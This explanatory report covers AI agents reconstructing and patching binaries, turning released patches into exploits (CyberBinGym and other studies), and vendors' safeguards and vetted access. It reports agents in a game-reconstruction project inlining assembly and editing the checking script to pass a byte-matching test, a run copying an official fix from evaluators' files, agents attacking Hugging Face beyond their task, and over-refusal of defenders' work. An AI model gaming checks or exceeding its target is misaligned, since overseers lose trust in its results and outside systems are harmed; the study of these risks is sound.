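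Reviewers should also read the machine instructions, since a decompiler can produce incorrect code for the patched function. Yang and Nagy report in *BIN2WRONG* that such errors are frequent when the program's logic or data structures are complicated.

### Byte matching in game reconstruction

People who reconstruct the source code of old games often use a stricter check called byte matching. They compile their reconstructed code with the original compiler and settings, and a function passes only if its machine code is identical to that in the shipped program. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that this gives an agent a clear pass or fail without a person grading its work, so the agent can keep trying for hours.

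A project from October 2026 shows what can happen without such a check. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes three months of work with AI agents on a commercial first-person shooter. *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, from Tom's Hardware, identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009. The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, mostly with Claude Sonnet 5, and read the binary through IDA.

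In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They reconstructed about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but Heumann found it "semantically wrong". The agents had given functions the wrong inputs and laid out data incorrectly. They had invented some logic and left out logic they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple reads of the game's settings with far slower table searches.

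The reviewing agent had the original game to compare against, but nobody had defined what counted as correct. The project also aimed to modernise the game, so some differences from the original were acceptable. When a worker left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept it without checking the original. Heumann compares this to an accidental prompt injection. A reviewer of a binary patch would face the same risk if the agent that wrote the patch also explained it.

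Heumann's team then postponed the modernisation and added an automatic check. According to CodeReport Global, the check compiled each reconstructed function with the original tools and compared the resulting bytes with the original. For references to other code and data, it instead verified that each led to the same place, even if the stored distance differed.

Some agents tried to get around the check by putting assembly instructions directly into the C++ code, which can reproduce the right bytes without reconstructing readable source. Others tried to edit the checking script so that it would skip their functions. The team moved the check to a separate automated system and used a stored fingerprint of the script to detect changes. Anyone who lets an agent patch a binary should likewise keep the tests and the original file where the agent can't alter them. Read access can also be a problem.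 *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes a badly configured run in which Claude Code found the official fix among the evaluators' files and made identical edits.

Tom's Hardware reports that by October the project had reconstructed 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann had described the game as fully playable. He estimates that the work used 600 to 700 billion tokens, though some of the logs are lost. The check was probably the main reason the code improved, but the project also had more time and, by the end, more agents (17, according to TechSpot).

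The 16% of functions that exist but don't match aren't necessarily wrong. Compilers can turn equivalent source code into different instructions, and some are very sensitive to small changes. *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026) describes how people and agents matched all 2,145 functions in Snowboard Kids. The game's compiler, IDO 5.3, often chose completely different registers after a tiny change to the C. Working out what a function did was usually easier than finding C that compiled to the right bytes, and about 4.8% of the matching contributions involved help from experts. A defender who doesn't know which compiler the vendor used, or can't obtain it, may not be able to use this check.

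When a whole program compiled from the new source matches the original, including its data and addresses, its behaviour needs no further testing because the processor runs the same instructions for every possible input. The match doesn't prove that the names, types or comments in the new source are right.

### Why byte matching can't verify a fix

Byte matching proves that a reconstruction behaves like the original, flaws included. A fix has to change that behaviour, so the patched binary cannot match the original byte for byte.

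Matching can still help a defender prepare for a fix. The defender first reconstructs the vulnerable function until it matches, which rules out the kind of layout error that broke the recompiled `blake2b_init`. The defender then edits the source and compiles it with the same tools. A defender who has reconstructed the whole program can compare again to confirm that every other function still matches, apart from adjusted references.

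Comparing the patched program with the original can't show whether the edited function is correct, because the patch is meant to change that function. On the router, a correct limit of 63 characters and a faulty limit of 64 might differ by a single byte, and both versions would differ from the old program. Only a check based on what the function should do, such as a test with a 64-character name, can distinguish them.

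## Turning released patches into attacks

A defender compares the old and new versions of a program to check that a patch changes only what it should. An attacker can make the same comparison with a vendor's update to find out what was wrong with the old version, which many people still run. Analysts call this patch diffing. The flaws it uncovers are n-day vulnerabilities, which have a fix that some machines don't have yet. Anthropic considers n-days more dangerous in some ways than zero-days, which the vendor hasn't fixed, because a patch shows attackers where to find the flaw.

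### Why a fix reveals the flaw

The router's patched function rejects device names longer than 63 characters, which the old one accepts. Anyone who finds the new check in the update learns which function is faulty and which inputs trigger the fault. The check doesn't show what an attacker could do with such an input, which might only crash the router.

Analysts had long worked out attacks from patches by hand. In 2008, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, gave the first public demonstration that software could do it. Their system compared the binaries from before and after a patch and listed the checks that appeared only in the new one. It turned each check into a formula for the inputs that would fail it, then used a constraint solver to search for such an input. Running the old program on that input then showed whether it did any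 harm.

The system succeeded with all five Microsoft programs in the study, usually within minutes. The fastest case took under 30 seconds, including the comparison. For three of the five flaws, the researchers knew of no public exploit.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that this method automated only one of the many steps in a working attack, and only in certain cases. That is a fair description of much of the work. Three of the five inputs at first only crashed a program, and the researchers had to repeat the attack until the memory layout happened to allow them to take control. A fourth froze the machine, and the fifth exposed protected files. The method also worked only on fixes that add a check, so it couldn't handle one that enlarges a buffer, like the Linux graphics driver fix that Li and colleagues used as an example. A coding agent doesn't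 have this restriction, because it can read any kind of change and try to work out the reason for it.

### How long the old version stays in use

Brumley and colleagues worried that whoever received a patch first could attack computers that would not receive it for hours. They cited measurements showing that it took about a day for 80% of the computers that used Windows Update to contact it.

Organisations take much longer than that to install updates. Verizon's annual report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop, they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organisation had more of these flaws to fix. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted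 vulnerability research, so AI doesn't explain the decline. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) says that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied the patching data and sells tools for managing vulnerabilities.

Open-source developers often put a fix in the public source code days or weeks before they release a new version. During that time, attackers can study the fix, but ordinary users have nothing to install. With closed-source software, outsiders usually can't study a fix until the updated binary is released.

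Equipment that no longer receives updates stays vulnerable indefinitely. When the maintainers of an open-source library publish a fix, they also reveal a flaw in every abandoned router that contains an old copy.

### A test with 100 real flaws

CyberBinGym (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether agents can turn binary patches into attacks. It has 100 tasks based on real flaws in 53 open-source projects, including image viewers, network software and cryptographic libraries. For each task, an agent receives the old and fixed versions as stripped binaries, along with Ghidra, a debugger and other tools. It gets no source code, description of the flaw or web search.

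Half of the programs have more than about 2,800 functions, and the largest has nearly 18,000. The agent must also separate the fix from unrelated changes, because the median pair of versions differs by about 1,000 lines of source code across about 30 files.

The researchers score two results separately:

- **Triggering the flaw.** The agent submits an input that must cause the expected memory error in the old version and no error in the fixed one. The researchers test it on copies of both programs with added memory checks, which the agent never sees.
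- **Exploiting the program.** The old version also runs as a service in a separate container, and the agent must use it to read a secret file there. The researchers then go through the log by hand. They reject a secret that the agent got by tampering with the test environment or by using a command feature already built into the program.

| Model and agent | Triggered the flaw | Exploited the program | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
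|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in Codex | 88% | 20% | $28.11 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 85% | 6% | $14.90 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 64% | 0% | $38.34 | 5.8 hours |

Dividing the cost of the whole test by the number of successes gives GPT-5.6's cost per exploit:

100 × $28.11 / 20 ≈ $141

The same calculation gives about $248 per exploit for Opus 5, even though Opus was cheaper at triggering flaws ($18 each, against $32 for GPT-5.6). These averages include failed attempts but not the time of the people who set up the test. An attacker targeting a particular program could not count on getting an exploit for $141, since GPT-5.6 failed on four out of five programs.

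Exploits are rarer than triggers because a crash requires only that the program mishandle memory. To take control, an attacker must also influence what the program writes and where, and the altered data must affect what the program does later. Some flaws may not allow this. But on the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited, Opus 5 got no further than a crash on 13 and Kimi K3 on 17, so the limit was often the agent's ability.

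GPT-5.6 exploited eight of the 15 flaws in which a program follows an invalid address, but only four of the 40 in which it reads or writes outside a buffer. These out-of-bounds errors are the most common kind in practice, and the benchmark deliberately underrepresents them. Weighting the results by each kind of flaw's frequency in public vulnerability records would lower GPT-5.6's exploitation rate from 20% to about 18%.

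The more complex programs were not obviously harder to exploit. GPT-5.6 exploited 27.5% of the tasks that the researchers had rated most complex and 15% of the others. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that a larger program may give an attacker more to use after the first crash, though the groups of tasks are too small to confirm this.

### What the fixed version contributes

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 on 20 tasks with and without the fixed binary to measure how much the patch helps. GPT-5.6 triggered 90% of the flaws with the fixed binary, up from 55% without it, and exploited 25% of the programs, up from 10%. The average cost fell from $36.59 to $31.42.

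The fixed version showed the agent where to look. In one program, the new code recalculated an address after enlarging a buffer, which meant the old code had kept using an outdated address. Without the fixed version, the agent never got past a general survey of that program. The agent could also run each test input on both versions, and a crash in only the old one suggested that the agent had found the right flaw.

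Exploitation rose by only three tasks, from two to five, and GPT-5.6's results vary widely between runs. When the researchers ran it three times on each of 20 tasks, it exploited the program in 11.7% of runs but exploited 25% of the programs at least once. The rise in triggering, from 11 tasks to 18, is harder to attribute to chance.

GPT-5.6 also triggered the flaw in 11 of the 20 programs without seeing a patch, so even keeping the fixes completely secret would not have hidden those flaws from an agent looking for them.

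The researchers also had GPT-5.6 read the logs of all 26 successful exploits in the main test, from both GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, and judge what part the patch had played. In 17, comparing the old and patched versions pointed the agent to the flaw it exploited. In seven, the comparison influenced the search less directly, and in two its role was unclear from the logs. In four of the seven indirect cases, the agent found the flaw the patch had fixed, decided it wasn't useful enough and found another. The test ran only the old version as a target, so it doesn't show whether installing the update would have stopped those attacks.

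Giving agents a written description of the flaw made little difference. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered 43 flaws with descriptions instead of 45 without them, and produced 10 exploits instead of 12. Kimi K3 triggered 35 flaws with descriptions instead of 32, and produced one exploit instead of none. A short security notice may add little for a strong agent that already has both binaries.

### Hardening and the limits of the test

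Compilers and operating systems offer protections, called hardening, that make flaws harder to exploit. A stack canary is a secret value next to a function's return address. The program checks this value before using the address and stops if an overflow has changed it. Address randomisation loads the program at a different place in memory each time, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. Other settings stop the processor from executing data on the stack, make important tables read-only, or add length checks to common copying functions.

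Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, rebuilt them with a set of these protections, and ran the model on them again. It still triggered 15 of the flaws but exploited only two programs. Both exploits altered data that the protections left writable outside the stack. In another program, the canary stopped an overflow that had previously given the agent control.

Hardening probably explains only part of the drop from 20 exploits to two. The researchers chose these programs because GPT-5.6 had exploited them once, and it often fails to repeat a success. The published rates from the three-run test imply that it didn't exploit any program all three times, so rerunning it on the original 20 binaries would probably also have produced fewer than 20 exploits. Still, the result suggests that the 20% rate in the main test applies mostly to programs without full protection,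 which are common in old embedded equipment.

CyberBinGym differs from a real attack in several ways, some of which made the tasks easier. The flaws are historical, so information about them may have appeared in the models' training data, although the researchers saw no apparent memorisation in the logs they inspected. The models ran without their usual safeguards, under programmes for vetted users. A helper program gave access to the secret file as soon as an agent could run commands, whereas a real intruder may face more obstacles. All the flaws are memory errors, so the results don't cover other kinds, such as faulty password checks.

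However, newer models already outperform those in the study, so today's exploitation rates are probably higher than the study found. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench.

### Routine Linux updates

*Patch2Vuln*, from May 2026, tests an earlier step, explaining what an update fixed. GPT-5.5 received material from 25 pairs of Ubuntu Linux packages, of which 20 were security updates and five were controls with no security fix. The model had no web access and saw no security notices, but it saw package names and any function names left in the files.

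The tools ran in a fixed order before the model read any code. Ghidra and Ghidriff, a comparison tool built on Ghidra, listed the functions that had changed. A ranking program then moved likely security fixes to the top, such as functions with a new size limit or a changed memory allocation. The model read the top-ranked functions and wrote a first assessment. It then chose tests from a short menu, and after the system ran them on both the unpatched and patched versions, the model revised its assessment.

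GPT-5.5 identified code from the security fix in 10 of the 20 updates and named the right type of flaw in 11. It didn't report a flaw in any of the five controls, although three of them contained real changes, in one case to 727 functions.

Most of the failures happened before the model read anything. In six updates, the comparison or ranking left out the relevant function, and in at least four of those the tool reported no changed functions. In a seventh, the system dropped the function while preparing the material for the model. The model received the relevant function in the other 13 updates and recognised it in ten.

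Testing rarely confirmed the model's assessments. Tests found a visible difference in behaviour for only two updates, both to the network tool tcpdump, and none caused a crash. For Expat, a library that reads XML files, the model correctly recognised new protection against integer overflow, but none of 41 tests showed a difference between the versions. Triggering such a flaw may require an extremely large input, and the system kept its tests small. It was not meant to produce exploits.

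The 50% in this study and the 88% in CyberBinGym measure different things, but how the agents worked probably explains some of the gap. CyberBinGym's agents used newer models and could keep testing for hours. They also chose their own tools, so they could try another comparison tool when one missed a change. Every CyberBinGym task also had a known input that triggered the flaw, which isn't true of every security update.

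### Recent fixes for Firefox and Windows

Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem of old flaws. In June, Anthropic published tests of several Claude models on flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that these flaws became public in January and February, after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

For Firefox, the models worked from 18 flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about twelve hours, Claude Opus 4.8 produced two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. At that speed, an attacker would have had the first exploit within an hour of Mozilla publishing the fix in its source code, 18 days before users could install the repaired version.

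The Windows test is closer to ordinary patch diffing because the model had no source code. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026), it received the old and new binaries, Microsoft's list of function names, a Ghidra decompilation, a list of changed functions and the public security notice. This is everything an attacker could get on the day of the update, but it's much more than CyberBinGym's agents had. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview produced 16 working exploits across both programs, which leaves eight for Windows. It also relays Anthropic's caution that developing an exploit is only one step in a real campaign. The attacker still has to find vulnerable targets, for example.

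*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an October test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, on Firefox. The model used fixes that Mozilla had published as source code but not yet shipped. It built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer, and these attacks worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 by then, including the cost of building the test environment.

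Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about the same total spending. The published fix alone wasn't enough for the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions, which also relied on an unpublished second flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They haven't tested open-weight models on patches that exist only as binaries.

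### What attackers have done so far

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Google's researchers had found an attack system, exploit_agent, on an exposed server. The system works much like these experiments. It was designed to examine developers' updates, work out which flaws they fixed and attack computers that hadn't installed the updates, without a person directing each step. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, adds that the server also held data stolen from victims and that the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

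Google didn't disclose how many attacks succeeded, and the stolen data doesn't show which of the operator's tools obtained it. Much web software is available as source code, so the system may not have needed to analyse binaries. But the case shows that someone outside a laboratory has tried to automate the whole sequence.

*Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* ("Ten minutes from patch to attack"; Cornelißen, 2026) describes the fastest reported reaction to a fix. In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the OCaml programming language, published a fix for public review. About ten minutes later, his web server's logs showed requests testing for the same kind of flaw. The repaired version came out two weeks after that. The timing could be a coincidence, because automated scanners send such requests to public servers all the time.

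The average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that attacks begin, on average, before the patch is released. Those early attackers can't have learned about the flaw from the patch, so the average is a poor measure of how fast attackers analyse patches. Some flaws are attacked both before and after a patch comes out. At least two groups attacked flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

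Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that 32% of the break-ins Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blames most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. The more capable agents arrived in 2026, and there are no figures for that year yet.

### Who gains from faster analysis

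The main argument that attackers gain is that agents could shorten the time between a patch's release and a working exploit. If the exploit is ready before an organisation installs the patch, the organisation is exposed until it does. With the median installation time of 43 days after release, an exploit that takes 30 days to develop leaves 13 days of exposure. If an agent develops it in one day, the exposure is 42 days.

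Many attackers, however, never needed to turn patches into attacks quickly. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, told Matthews that attackers mostly still go after known flaws that nobody has fixed, though with much greater speed and scale. An attacker who uses a two-year-old flaw in an abandoned router gains little by analysing new patches faster. Under the formula, the gain from speed is also limited. Cutting the development time from a day to an hour adds less than a day of exposure, whereas installing the patch a day sooner removes a full day.

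A second argument is that agents make these attacks cheaper and reduce the skill they require. Patch diffing used to take specialists days or weeks, which limited how many flaws attackers tried to exploit. At roughly $141 per exploit, or even $1,000, an attacker could try every update from hundreds of vendors and keep the exploits that work. The attacker could then use each one against every unpatched machine, though it may fail on some because machines differ in their versions, settings and protections. These differences seem a weaker defence than they used to be, because an agent that wrote the first exploit can also try to adapt it.

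Defenders who can't install every update at once could use the same analysis to find the ones that matter for their own systems and install those first. Akamai's *Patch Wednesday* describes a system of language models that compares Windows files before and after Microsoft's monthly updates and reports what each fix does and how an attacker might reach the flaw. The system produced a successful report more than 80% of the time without human help. Anyone repairing a binary without the source code can also use the comparison to see what a fix has to do.

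But an organisation that must test updates or wait for a chance to restart its machines remains just as exposed until it installs the patch, even if it understands its exposure better after reading a report. An attacker can act on the analysis at once, which is probably the most important difference between the two sides.

Defenders also hope to find and fix flaws before attackers do. This could eventually leave fewer flaws to exploit, but each published fix exposes people who haven't installed it. Finding more flaws also means more patches to install, while organisations are installing a smaller share of them than before.

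Ament and colleagues take no position on whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall, and no study has measured this. On the evidence so far, browsers and other products that update themselves within days may become safer, while organisations that are slow to install patches and owners of unsupported equipment are likely to be less safe.

### Faster updates, stronger programs and later disclosure

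Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since their attacks took less than two days. They recommend moving fixes from test versions to the public release sooner. They also advise against publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine.

Weekly updates suit a browser better than a hospital scanner or an engine controller, where each change needs testing and a faulty one can do serious harm. Small binary patches could help if they need less testing, as DARPA reports from its micropatching programme.

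Hardening is useful during the gap because it doesn't require anyone to react quickly. In the Firefox tests, GLM 5.3 became able to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the target files until it found more flaws. But the vendor normally has to add such protections when it compiles the program. The owner of an old device can usually only limit who can reach it over the network.

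A third group of proposals would keep information from attackers for longer. Open-source developers can discuss a fix privately and publish it only when the new version is ready, which closes the part of the gap before release. This embargo works only if nothing leaks, and an agent may need only a small hint to find the flaw. Before publishing the OCaml fix, Madhavapeddy told an agent only to look at how the library cleaned up file paths. In under a minute, it produced a working exploit for a test server on the same machine. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes that a rumour of a flaw can be enough, and quotes Willison's view that open-source projects need new procedures. However, Madhavapeddy already knew the code and where the flaw was, and a real rumour might point to the wrong place.

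Vendors of closed-source software sometimes withhold the details of a flaw for a while after releasing the update that fixes it. CyberBinGym suggests that this does little to stop a strong agent, since descriptions of the flaws didn't improve GPT-5.6's results when it had the binaries from before and after the update. Withholding the details does make it harder for defenders to decide which update to install first.

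Brumley and colleagues proposed three ways to protect the patch itself. First, a vendor could obfuscate it, so that a comparison shows changes almost everywhere. This would probably defeat simple comparison tools, but SRE-Bench's protections barely lowered GPT-6 Astra's score. Obfuscation would also hinder anyone who later had to repair the binary without the vendor's help. Second, the vendor could send updates through a peer-to-peer network, in which users' computers pass them on to each other, so that everyone receives them at about the same time. Third, it could distribute the patch encrypted and publish the short key once most computers have a copy.

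Encryption would give everyone the same chance to install the fix before anyone could study it. Computers that are offline when the key is released would miss that chance, and everyone else would have to wait for a fix that already exists. This delay could be harmful if attackers are already using the flaw. Encryption also would not help an organisation that takes 43 days to install an update, because attackers would have the key from the day it was released.

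## Model safeguards, vetted access and open-weight models

A software vendor can't stop attackers from comparing the binaries it releases, but a company that runs a language model can refuse to help them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on servers they control, so every request passes through their systems, but it is hard to decide which requests to refuse.

### Why a request rarely reveals its purpose

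Some steps in repairing a binary are also useful to attackers. If a user gives an agent a router's firmware and asks for a device name that crashes the program, the agent does the same work whether the user needs that input to check a patch or as a first step towards an exploit. Similarly, overwriting a debugger check can help an analyst study a faulty program or help a pirate remove its copy protection.

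A binary is also weaker evidence of who the user is than source code, because anyone can download a router's firmware, while someone who has a company's private source code probably works there. Agents also split a job into many small steps, and a request to decompile one function looks harmless whatever its purpose.

In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 triggered far more flaws than it could exploit. O'Shei (2026) therefore overstates the case in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* by arguing that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. Because the two tasks differ, a provider could help users reproduce a crash but refuse to help exploit the flaw. A skilled attacker could still use the crash to write the exploit by hand.

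### Refusals, filters and monitoring

Providers combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen its work and can block it. They can also send suspicious requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with some requests when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a system that monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use throughout a task, mainly to catch the model exceeding its instructions. If the system flags an action, Codex may ask the user to review it, while a task running through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as high risk.

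One of OpenAI's own tests shows which safeguard does most of the blocking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as for chains of exploits or ways around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters removed for vetted users | 2.0% |
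| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's training. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less. For example, it accepted a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. A thief could use it to get into the Mac owner's accounts, which is why OpenAI checks who users are before giving them this model.

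### Terms for ordinary and vetted users

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model to reach Critical, the top cybersecurity level in the Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to rate dangerous abilities. OpenAI says a model at this level, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

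At launch, ordinary customers could use Astra to review code for security flaws and patch them, but it refused to write proof-of-concept exploits. This rule suits a developer with source code and a test suite better than someone patching a binary, who may only be able to check the fix by running an input that triggers the flaw. How much the rule hinders binary patching depends largely on whether the safeguards also block inputs that only crash the program.

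OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their safeguards for users they have vetted:

| Access | Who can get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches with general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations doing advanced security research | Developing exploits and testing defences with specialised models |
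| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Security operations and analysis of flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Simulated attacks, but not work that could cause large-scale damage |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A few organisations | Testing the protections of power grids, air traffic, bank transfers and similar systems |

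Applicants to Daybreak must prove their identity, sign legal statements and accept monitoring. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, which makes it harder for an attacker to steal an account with reduced safeguards. Daybreak's current description doesn't list reverse engineering by name, but in May, Tech Now's *OpenAI Daybreak* (2026) included it among the tasks that OpenAI's models refused less often for verified users.

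OpenAI has widened access since September. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. It also rates this version Critical. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, and that by default they had to connect from approved networks. OpenAI also opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers and offered more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue.

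The main benefit of a specialised model for reverse engineering may be that it refuses less often. When Spence and colleagues ran SRE-Bench without safeguards, GPT-5.6-Cyber fully solved the binaries in 56.8% of attempts, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary Sol.

A model with fewer safeguards can also do harm while working for an honest user. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while pursuing a task. OpenAI later built a test that surrounds the model's target with other easily attacked services. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber went beyond its target in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. Someone who lets an agent test a router patch on a live network faces the same kind of risk.

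In April 2026, Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, to large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. It expected them to use the model for tasks including testing binaries without source code. In June, Anthropic still considered wider release too risky because, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had robust enough safeguards.

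On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has the three levels in the table. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, "block most cyber work". Vetted users get looser safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. In return, they accept closer monitoring, as LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) notes. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet new applicants for Specialized Access, according to 정's *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* ("Anthropic expands AI security verification to power and financial networks", 2026).

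Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026) reports that the programme covers malware reverse engineering. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains that people who use Claude through another company's coding tool can apply only if that company supports the programme.

Google has also put vetted defenders first. Riley reports that they received Gemini 4 Argon before other users when Google launched it in September.

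### What refusals cost legitimate users

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In SRE-Bench's public test on binaries, which used ordinary customers' safeguards, only 181 of Astra's 262 runs produced a result that Spence and colleagues could grade. They attribute the shortfall mainly to refusals, although the tasks test understanding of a program, not exploit development.

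Of the 81 missing results, 70 are from the 64 game binaries and six firmware binaries, where none of the runs could be graded. In the other three kinds of task, only 11 of 192 results are missing.

The firmware tasks involve taking control of a device, so a safeguard might wrongly flag them as an attack. The game tasks, despite looking harmless, may have triggered the safeguards because finding an input that makes a program do something unexpected is also how an exploit begins, though the paper gives no reason. Yet at least 53 of the 64 malware runs were not blocked. Someone planning a repair would have had trouble predicting which tasks would be blocked.

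The other closed models refused less often. GPT-5.6 Sol is missing eight results, Claude Opus 5 six and GPT-5.5 none. Claude Fable 5.1 is missing 39, though some of those runs may have exceeded the context window rather than been refused. 223 of Fable's runs went through, so safeguards that block most cyber work apparently allowed most of this reverse engineering.

A customer whose request Astra refuses could switch to Sol, which averaged 3.57 out of 6 on the games but cost more per binary. Vetted access might help more, but the public test didn't include Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access, so it doesn't show how many refusals either would prevent.

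### Models that anyone can download

Providers can enforce these rules only on models they run themselves. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without filters, monitoring or an identity check, and can train it further so that it stops refusing requests. Defenders benefit too, since a company analysing a client's confidential firmware can keep the file and the results on its own machines.

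SRE-Bench included two models from Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.2. All their runs could be graded, but both models were far behind the best closed models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fully solved only two binaries, and GLM-5.2 fully solved none.

DeepSeek's low price partly makes up for its weakness on easier, unprotected binaries, where it cost $0.34 per completed task, compared with $2.15 for Astra. On protected binaries, it completed so few tasks that its cost per completed task was $6.77, about twice Astra's.

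These figures probably understate what open-weight models can do for a defender or an attacker, because the test used DeepSeek's small, cheap Flash model and didn't include Kimi K3. Kimi K3 triggered most of the flaws in CyberBinGym, though it exploited none of the programs. On the edit itself, open-weight models can come very close to closed ones. In Chacón Sartori's test of short changes to machine code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did almost as well as Claude Opus 5.5 when both had disassembly.

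Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). The SRE-Bench results are roughly consistent with that estimate. In a test that included models from September, DeepSeek's model scored slightly below GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI's customers were already using in May. But the scores are too close to zero to measure the lag precisely.

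If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model with Astra's abilities would appear around March or April 2027. Anthropic made a similar forecast in June, when it expected abilities like those of Mythos to become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. However, the average lag is a poor guide to when open-weight models will be able to do a particular task. Ament and colleagues have already used one, GLM 5.3, to build working attacks on Firefox.

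### Does restriction buy enough time?

Supporters of restriction want defenders to use these months to repair software before attackers get equally good models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". Each new restricted model opens another window, so vetted defenders keep their advantage as long as closed models stay ahead.

An early search of Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has already released fixes for many of them, according to Riley. Mozilla was well placed to fix them because it has the source code, a security team and a browser that updates itself every week.

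Elsewhere, finding flaws has been easier than repairing them. 정 reports that Glasswing found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, of which Anthropic classed 33,000 as high-risk. These figures don't show how many had been fixed. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Security experts make the same point in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

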